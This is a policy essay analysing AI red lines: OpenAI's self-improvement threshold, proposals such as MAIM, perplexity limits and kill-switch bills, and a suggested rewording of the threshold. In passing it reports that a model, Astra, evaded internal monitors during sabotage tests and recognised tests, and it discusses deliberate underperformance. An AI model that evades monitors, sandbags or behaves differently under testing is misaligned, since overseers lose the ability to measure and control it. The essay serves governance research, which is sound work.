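The Safety Advisory Group's records from August would also help, because they should show when the group concluded that Astra was Critical and when OpenAI wrote the standards for such a model. OpenAI probably kept its promise if the standards came first, and probably broke it if the group reached its conclusion before 28 August and the standards were still unfinished when the large run restarted. An assessment of the unreleased model from July would show whether OpenAI applied the same definition to it as to Astra. The lawsuit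 might reveal some of these documents, although Bonta complains that OpenAI has so far given his office little beyond public material and redacted messages.

A crossing without an incident would be the clearest test of whether the threshold itself makes OpenAI stop. The framework's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement can be reached if a model makes a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI makes the same promise to halt there, but halting would mean giving up far more, because the dangerous capability would also be speeding up the company's own research. If OpenAI stopped at that point without a victim or a lawsuit forcing it to, the threshold would be a much more likely explanation than it is for the pauses of 2026.

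## Shared and legal AI red lines proposed in 2025 and 2026

In both of its 2026 disputes, OpenAI decided for itself what its threshold meant. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would shift responsibility for AI red lines from single companies to groups of companies or governments. Campaigners want an international agreement, and one group of strategists expects rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. OpenAI wants developers to adopt common limits, and Anthropic and two members of Congress have drafted emergency powers for the US government.

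### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Three nonprofit organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, asking governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed the call at launch, and the campaign's page now lists more than 300, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, one of the three organisations, said the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs" but to prevent one, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

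The campaigners want clear and verifiable red lines but leave governments to define them. Their letter was easier to sign because it doesn't commit signatories to any particular red line, much as Karnofsky's if-then commitments attract people who disagree about when danger will arrive. The campaigners also leave open what should happen after a crossing, asking for "robust enforcement mechanisms" without choosing any. According to *Global call for AI red lines*, they want an independent organisation to implement the agreement, and it would presumably decide whether a red line had been crossed.

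Until that organisation existed, an ambiguous report would go unanswered, as the Fudan claim about self-replication did. After that, its usefulness would depend on access, because a company or its government could refuse to let it test an unreleased model, as Syria kept UN inspectors out in spring 2013.

By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement, and seemed very unlikely to by the end of the month. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants at the summit also urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced AI under human control. Guterres's deadline is almost a year after the campaigners',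 and a framework for managing risk need not contain any red lines.

The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had come closer to the campaigners' request in September, when he called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). But Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that later that month President Trump told the General Assembly the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Other countries could still agree on red lines without the United States, but their agreement wouldn't bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google there.

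### Sabotage between rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a red line that needs no treaty. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one great power seemed about to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

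The red line prohibits any state from making a bid for dominance through AI. A state that crosses it could face anything from spying and blackmail to cyberattacks, strikes on nearby power plants and threats against targets unrelated to AI, according to passages quoted in *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*. Each state decides for itself whether a rival has crossed the line.

Critics object that the line is vague and that states can't see when a rival crosses it. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for superintelligence might look like ordinary business, because it could use the same data centres and staff as the next commercial model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state could miss a real advance, or could mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly.

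An example with invented numbers shows how serious the second error could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a real bid. Intelligence agencies would notice a real bid 80 per cent of the time and mistake normal activity for one 10 per cent of the time. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5 per cent. An alarm would therefore be correct only about 30 per cent of the time.

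A frightened government might attack anyway. Suppose that in the earlier formula for when to respond, a is the loss from ignoring a real bid, and the government sets it at 1,000 because it thinks its survival is at stake. If the loss from sabotage is 50, and a mistaken attack adds a further 150, the government will act once it thinks a bid is more than 200/1,150, or about 17 per cent, likely. It would therefore act on the 30 per cent alarm, and seven times out of ten it would be attacking a project that was no threat. Ambiguous evidence makes companies and governments hesitate when they expect to lose more by responding than by waiting. Under MAIM, waiting looks worse, so ambiguous evidence could start a conflict.

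In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) answer critics and restate the original argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are therefore likely whether or not anyone endorses them, and that the useful task is to make these threats more stable. According to Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)*, supporters also see MAIM as a foundation for international cooperation and verification.

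Verification would help a great deal. If inspections cut the false alarm rate in the example from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, an alarm would be right about 81 per cent of the time. But inspectors would need to know what to look for, so states would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang considered a more definite alternative, halting development once AI showed certain hazardous abilities, such as hacking, but dismissed it as "aspirational". Their reply is a good argument for reducing the danger of sabotage, but a much weaker one for relying on sabotage as a red line.

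Sabotage could also make later verification harder. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after the 2025 strikes, and a country that lost a data centre to sabotage might build the next one in secret.

### OpenAI's limits for all developers

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles, that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

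The proposal therefore calls for a halt at the threshold until the safeguards are ready. Altman and Brockman don't propose a level for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for a developer that goes past it. They think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

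That is too harsh if OpenAI means to settle the details with other developers, who would have little reason to accept a number it had already chosen. But the missing details are the ones that matter after a reported crossing. For example, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Someone could argue that Astra had already passed a limit based on whether people can monitor models, or that it had not because OpenAI's monitoring works well enough in normal use. The limits are also supposed to loosen over time, so a company accused of crossing one could say that safety methods had improved enough to justify moving it.

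To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token, where a probability of one half counts as one bit and a quarter as two. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from training models to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is worth tracking. He published OpenAI's scores even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

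In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), points out two obvious problems with using perplexity as a shared limit, though a number could avoid vague wording. The first is that perplexity covers only pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

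Second, scores from different developers aren't directly comparable, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with 600 bits of surprise in total. If one developer divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model averages 2.4 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.3. If another divides it into 200 tokens, its model averages 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Developers would still have to test their models on the same text and make sure none of the models had trained on it.

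Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do or how it compares with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity is therefore a poor substitute for a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, though it may still be useful as a warning that a much stronger model is coming. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed perplexity as a natural measure to track and set limits on. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, thought it much better than counting computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

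Developers already have a place to discuss such limits. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Altman hopes that talks about perplexity will help companies set the safety standards they promised in the accord. If they set those standards on the accord's terms, each company would still be checking itself.

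A shared limit could still improve on a private promise, because a company that paused at the limit would lose business to one that didn't, which gives competitors a reason to watch each other. They also understand the technology. But their accusations would be self-interested, so someone else would have to judge them.

### Emergency powers for the US government

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent safety tests and let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but only at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI* lists the four dangers that would justify blocking a model: biological, cyber, loss of control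 and automated AI research.

In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) describes the bill's "blocking order", which federal officials could use against a model that threatened catastrophic harm. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Officials would also have to show that the threat was "imminent" and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

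Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar" and thought the bill would leave people less safe than if Congress did nothing. He objected partly because it would stop states from enforcing tougher safety laws. In its June framework, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress enacted "a rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the framework's own measures. Critics could reasonably ask whether the October draft met that condition.

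Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the risk thresholds came directly from California law, and that the bill would leave companies liable and the government free to use its other powers. He also accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds. The numbers do come from California law, but California uses them for a different purpose. Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk to set which dangers a company must plan for in advance. The draft would use a similar definition to limit when the government can step in, and would add the tests of imminence and necessity.

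Because of those two tests, an ambiguous report would probably have no effect under the bill. Officials would have to prove that disaster was close and that no milder measure would work, while the company held most of the evidence. The single-incident rule creates another gap. If a model helped criminals carry out a thousand separate attacks that each caused $5 million in damage, it would contribute to $5 billion in losses, but no single attack would come near the limit.

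A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, depends more on how a model behaves. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), posted by Lieu's office. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Another article posted by Lieu's office mentions a model's attempts at concealment among the events that could lead to an order.

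### Capability triggers and harm triggers

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, and a harm trigger applies when damage has happened or is about to. The Kill Switch Act's behaviour triggers fall between the two, since a model can misbehave without hurting anyone. Two events from the summer of 2026 show how differently these triggers can work.

| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in, July | Critical finding for Astra, September |
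|---|---|---|
| Capability: OpenAI's Critical threshold | Disputed; OpenAI made no Critical finding | Met, by OpenAI's own finding |
| Behaviour: AI Kill Switch Act | Possibly met, depending on what the agents did | Probably not met by test results alone |
| Harm: Anthropic's draft bill | Probably not met; no reports of injuries or damage on that scale | Not met without an imminent threat |

The capability trigger was the only one that clearly applied to Astra, and it applied before any known disaster. It was also the one people argued about in July. Anthropic's draft probably would not have allowed an order in either case. The draft's limits are easier to apply because officials can count injured people and estimate damage, but by then it may be too late to protect the first victims.

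Harm can also be hard to attribute, as it was in Syria. After a cyberattack, investigators might know that a hospital had lost its records but not whether the attacker needed an AI model. A rule that covers any model that "materially" contributes to a disaster leaves plenty of room to argue about this. If officials act on forecasts of harm, as the draft allows, they still have to judge what the model can do, so they still face much of the uncertainty about capability.

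A high limit on harm may also lead people to tolerate smaller incidents. American officials estimated that Syria's chemical attacks before Ghouta had killed 100 to 150 people in total, so most of these attacks, which might have served as a warning, would probably have fallen below a limit of 50 deaths per attack.

Existing law offers little experience with capability triggers. Across twenty middle-power jurisdictions, most prohibitions address uses of AI rather than capabilities. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain kinds of social scoring. A court can decide whether an organisation broke such a ban by looking at what it did with a system, without measuring how capable the system was. But a ban on a use doesn't apply to a model that could help make a weapon and hasn't yet done so, which is the situation most company thresholds address.

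### Who rules when several parties share a line

A shared red line can let someone other than the accused company decide whether it was crossed, but that helps only if the decision-maker has the evidence and nothing to lose from the finding. The Homeland Security secretary would be independent of the companies but not of a president who told the UN that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". The secretary could find reasons to wait, as Reagan did over Pakistan.

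One remedy is to have one body determine whether a red line has been crossed and another decide how to respond. OpenAI's policy blueprint from June partly does this. According to *OpenAI offers a new policy blueprint*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also supported a California bill to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He called for mandatory federal rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

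Examiners can report a crossing without worrying about the expense of a shutdown if they aren't the ones who have to order it. The members of the chemical weapons treaty divided the work in much this way over Syria, though the inspectors' findings didn't compel anyone to act. It is unclear what would happen under OpenAI's blueprint if the evaluators found a model too dangerous to release.

Even when a report is ambiguous, independent examiners could publish how likely they think a crossing is, and a law or an agreement could attach a mild response, such as closer monitoring, to a moderate probability. None of the four proposals does this yet. In most of them, uncertainty favours the developer because nobody acts until someone proves a crossing. The exception is MAIM, where uncertainty favours the attacker because a state that waits for proof may lose its chance to respond.

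## How a capability threshold should be worded

Better wording can settle in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear, though it can't force a company to keep a promise. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is a good one to work on because the company may need it soon. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was the first model rated High for self-improvement that the company had released to the public.

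### The text of the self-improvement threshold

OpenAI describes the Critical level as recursive self-improvement, or "fully automated AI R&D" (research and development). A model can reach it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. It can also reach it by causing "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI makes the same promise to halt here as it does for hacking.

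The threshold has all four flaws that Altman and Miller found in nuclear limits. It is arbitrary, because nothing special happens at five times the 2024 pace. At four times that pace for a year, OpenAI would gain four years' worth of progress without meeting the lagging indicator. At five times the pace for four months, it would gain only 20 months' worth but might have to halt.

The threshold is also imprecise. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a "superhuman" agent has to beat an average researcher or the best one, how large an improvement counts as "generational", or how many months count as "several".

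Outsiders can't verify a crossing, since only OpenAI knows how fast its unreleased models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI. Release dates are a poor measure of that pace if companies keep their best research models for themselves.

Finally, the threshold is incomplete because thousands of agents as good as an ordinary researcher could automate OpenAI's research without any of them being superhuman. The company would then have to wait for the lagging indicator, which takes months.

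### The published criticism and the best reply

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threshold takes effect too late, that OpenAI itself decides whether it has been crossed, and that nobody can measure a crossing. If the threshold's "several months" means six, and progress immediately reaches and stays at five times the old pace, OpenAI makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace before it has to stop. The post rounds this up to about three years and predicts that the pace will keep rising in the meantime. It dismisses the leading indicator, a model that does research better than the best humans, because by then there would be too little time to act.

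On self-judgement, the post cites the safety report for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Outside organisations had tested that model for biology and hacking abilities and for deliberate underperformance, but none had tested it for self-improvement. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests another gap. It lists tests of Critical ability in biology and hacking, but for self-improvement it lists only tests of High ability and "additional informational assessments".

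The post also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The conditions are fairly strict, since OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. But OpenAI would judge the risk itself, and a lower standard for safeguards would also make it easier to end a halt.

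Critical isn't OpenAI's only protection, which is the best reply to the objection that it comes too late. High comes first, and OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. The post compares OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one, but Anthropic's policy no longer requires a general halt at that point, which makes a lower threshold easier to adopt.

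A high number also makes a false alarm less likely. The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to reach a given result in pretraining halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 per cent confidence interval). If OpenAI compared two independent estimates with that much error, one for 2024 and one for today, they could differ by a factor of about 2.3 from error alone. A measured doubling might therefore be only error, while a fivefold increase would be hard to explain that way. This rough calculation understates the error OpenAI would face, because a few months of data would be noisier than the years behind Epoch's estimate, and researchers measure gains from later stages of training even less precisely.

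The reply therefore defends the choice of five reasonably well, but it doesn't justify waiting several months at that pace. It also doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI is judging itself. OpenAI has good reason to keep its research secret from competitors, but it could let an examiner see the evidence in confidence.

### What researchers and policy experts think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to address it.

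Even supporters saw what the study calls a "specification problem". A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can pass the benchmark without being able to automate research. People can argue indefinitely about whether a model has achieved "autonomous self-improvement", even though the term describes the danger well.

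Participants also worried about timing. A former employee of a leading AI company said that setting lines too early could hold back useful work, and setting them too late would make them useless when needed. Another former employee called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

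The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had a larger sample. The researchers invited 379 people, most from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores for some of the statements relevant to wording.

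| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainties | 1.38 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Companies should pause if a system exceeds a capability threshold and they can't protect it adequately | 0.83 |
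| AI companies should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 0.79 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Support was much stronger for outside checks than for numbers, and about a third of respondents were neutral on numbers. OpenAI's threshold includes a number but doesn't require an outside check, nearly the reverse of what these experts wanted.

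The survey took place before any of the AI crossing reports described earlier, so the experts hadn't seen how companies would respond. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have made thresholds look more popular than they are. Both studies record opinions, so neither can show that a particular wording works.

### A measurable proxy or a description of the danger

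The LessWrong post proposes replacing OpenAI's definition with a measurable proxy for the danger, METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The post proposes a halt when the time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would do the measuring.

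This would be much easier to apply than "superhuman research-scientist agent", but it has the drawback that the forecasting researcher described. Fifteen of the 25 people in the interview study distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. A model might complete two-month programming projects but choose poor experiments, in which case a halt would come too early. Or a company might speed up its research enormously with many agents working on shorter tasks, and the halt would come too late.

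A company can also train its models to do well on a test, or avoid training them on the skills the test measures. Netanyahu's limit on Iran's medium-enriched uranium had a similar weakness, since Iran stayed below the limit while installing more centrifuges.

A threshold can use both, with the description as the rule and the proxy as evidence. A high score would then create a presumption that the model had crossed the threshold, which the company could try to rebut, and a low score wouldn't settle the question if other evidence pointed to a crossing. The drawback is that the result depends on the judgment of whoever weighs the evidence. The nuclear record shows how each kind of wording fails alone, but the case for combining them is mostly argument, because no AI company has yet tested the combination in a serious dispute.

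### An alert level below the line

Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each of its main capability thresholds. Its early-warning tests are meant to show whether a model might reach the threshold before the next round of testing. In spring 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert level for help with cyberattacks. The company reported that the model had not reached the threshold but that a later version might within months. It also said it was speeding up work on safeguards.

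That example shows that a company can readily admit to an alert, probably because the admission doesn't stop a release. The alert may not have made anyone safer, though, since Google DeepMind might have built the safeguards anyway.

The High level has a similar role in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches High, but the only measure it lists for self-improvement at that level is stronger security. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it also added monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that the model was at High, but doubted that these steps would be enough when they were most needed.

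An alert level has to be low enough to leave time to prepare. The LessWrong post assumes that the time horizon doubles about every three and a half months. If a company hypothetically needs seven months to build its safeguards, the horizon will double twice before they are ready, so the alert has to be at a quarter of the final threshold. For a two-month threshold, that means tasks of about two weeks. If the horizon grows twice as fast, it will double four times in those seven months, and the alert has to be at a sixteenth of the threshold, or less than three days' work.

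Self-improvement needs an unusually early alert, because it shortens the time available to respond. But an alert that early is more likely to be a false alarm, and staff may stop taking alerts seriously if nothing happens after the first few.

### The burden of proof

A threshold can require safeguards only once someone proves a crossing, or it can require them until the company rules one out. The second rule has better evidence behind it than any other wording choice discussed here. Anthropic added safeguards over biological weapons, and OpenAI added them over Astra's hacking ability, before either company had proof of a crossing.

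*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then have to justify continuing even if nobody had reported a crossing. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on rules to put them into practice.

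The drawback of "act unless ruled out" is that developers may eventually be unable to rule out any crossing. Once models pass all the easy tests, every new model needs the safeguards, and companies have a reason to lower the standard for ruling one out. Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 employees shows how that standard can fall.

A threshold should therefore state how much doubt is acceptable, for example a 10 per cent chance of a crossing. But nobody can calculate such a figure reliably. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident partly because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system. The 10 per cent figure would be a judgement, but outsiders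 could question it.

### Missing and blocked tests

Under "act unless ruled out", a company must also decide how to treat a missing test. By the reasoning that Brewer and Miller applied to lost inspections in Iran, it could count a required test as failed if it hasn't run the test, has refused an examiner access, or has reason to think the model underperformed on purpose.

OpenAI already accepts part of this idea. If a model deliberately underperforms, the company may assess it by "a conservative upper bound" on what it would otherwise have scored. Deliberate underperformance is becoming a more pressing problem because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes.

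Tests are sometimes missing for innocent reasons, such as a broken computer or a shortage of qualified testers. Developers may not yet have a good test for the Critical threshold in self-improvement, so a strict rule that halts work whenever a test is missing would stop them immediately. It would be fairer to allow a short period for repairs and to require a milder response than a full halt. The case for such a rule rests on argument, not experience, because neither the United States nor any AI company has formally adopted one and then had to enforce it.

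### Graded responses

A milder response is easier to justify on weak evidence, as the earlier formula for when a declarer responds showed. But between ordinary development and a halt, OpenAI's framework has no response that depends on how likely a crossing is.

Two cases offer some support for graded responses, though they don't prove that such responses work. Reagan avoided imposing an all-or-nothing penalty on Pakistan, as Congressman Leach had predicted, but nobody knows whether he would have imposed a smaller one. OpenAI accepted partial restrictions on Astra while it was still unsure.

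The response may never go beyond the mildest step. After Syria's first chemical attacks, the United States gave the rebels more aid, but this didn't stop further attacks. Each step therefore needs its own trigger and a date on which the response becomes stronger unless the evidence improves.

Companies currently avoid that kind of detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was Anthropic's 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but by the paper's calculation, a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

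### An outside judge and a deadline

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides when each trigger applies. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. OpenAI sets no time limit for that research, so a reported crossing can stay unresolved indefinitely. OpenAI also promises outside tests only when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

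Experts in the Oxford survey strongly favoured outside verification, and the disputes of 2026 show why it would help. OpenAI never published a finding on the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and no outsider had the authority to demand one.

An examiner would need access to secret research and might come to depend on the company for work. A 30-day deadline may also force the examiner to guess. Letting examiners publish a probability with their reasons would help, as would deciding in advance what happens if they miss the deadline. Without the second step, a company could gain by being slow to hand over documents.

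Evidence that companies have a conflict of interest supports using an outside judge, as does the chemical weapons inspectors' record of identifying culprits when governments disputed who was responsible. The case for a deadline is inferred from what happens without one.

### No loosening while a report is pending

When Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, the company had not yet decided whether Astra was Critical, and it could have applied a looser version to Astra without breaking any rule. Anthropic had also relaxed a security requirement shortly before releasing the first model subject to it.

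Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments seemed to have weakened without a clear reason. They argue that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

A simple remedy is to let a company tighten its threshold at any time but not loosen it while a report is pending. This could trap a company with a badly written rule, and opponents could file one weak report after another to keep the text frozen. To prevent such filings, an examiner would have to reject reports without evidence. There is good evidence of the problem, but nobody has tried this remedy.

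### The threshold rewritten

The version below applies these choices to OpenAI's threshold. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real examiner and company would need to test them.

1. OpenAI's AI systems, taken together, reach Critical when they can do nearly all of the company's research without human direction, or when they raise the pace of progress to five times the 2024 rate for eight weeks.
2. Before each large training run, OpenAI publishes the tests and the measure of progress it will use, and the results that would create a presumption of Critical. Reassuring results do not override other strong evidence.
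3. The alert level is twice the 2024 rate, or a model that can complete half of a set of research tasks that take people two weeks. At this level, OpenAI logs all research by AI agents, requires a person to approve every large experiment, and repeats its tests each month.
4. OpenAI starts no larger training run unless it can show that the chance of Critical is below 10 per cent. It may not count a test that has been missing, blocked or unreliable for 30 days as evidence of safety.
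5. An outside examiner with the same access as OpenAI's researchers rules within 30 days on any report that comes with evidence, and publishes a probability. If a crossing is more likely than not, OpenAI halts development until its safeguards for Critical are working and the examiner has confirmed this. If the examiner misses the deadline, no larger run may start until there is a ruling.
6. OpenAI may tighten these rules at any time but may not loosen them while a report is pending.

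The rewrite keeps OpenAI's fivefold figure for the halt, because a smaller increase could be a measurement error. A doubling triggers only the alert, where a mistake does less damage. Eight weeks at five times the 2024 rate equals 40 weeks of progress at that rate, compared with 30 months if OpenAI waits half a year. The first clause also covers a large number of ordinary agents, which the word "superhuman" did not.

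Suppose an employee reports that AI agents have run most of OpenAI's experiments for the past ten weeks. By the company's own figures, progress is two to six times the 2024 rate, depending on the tests used and on how much of the gain comes from extra computing power. A test of whether the agents can choose good research questions is unreliable because the agents seem to recognise it.

| Question | Current wording | Rewritten wording |
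|---|---|---|
| Is there an immediate response? | None required by the report itself | Yes, since even the lowest estimate reaches the alert level |
| Can the next, larger training run start? | Yes, unless OpenAI decides that the systems are Critical | No, because OpenAI can't show that the chance is below 10 per cent |
| Who decides, and by when? | OpenAI, with no deadline | An outside examiner, within 30 days |
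| Can OpenAI loosen the threshold first? | Yes | No |

Under the current wording, OpenAI could reasonably answer that ten weeks isn't "several months" and that the lower estimates are far below five times the 2024 rate. Its Safety Advisory Group could ask for more research. If the true rate was six times that of 2024 and the research took another four months, OpenAI would make another two years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone had to decide.

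Suppose the examiner puts the chance of a crossing at 40 per cent. Under the rewritten wording, OpenAI doesn't have to halt, but it has to keep the alert measures in place and can't start the larger run until it has better evidence. If the true rate turns out to be two, OpenAI will have delayed that run for a month or more over a threshold its systems hadn't reached, and a competitor may have overtaken it in that time.
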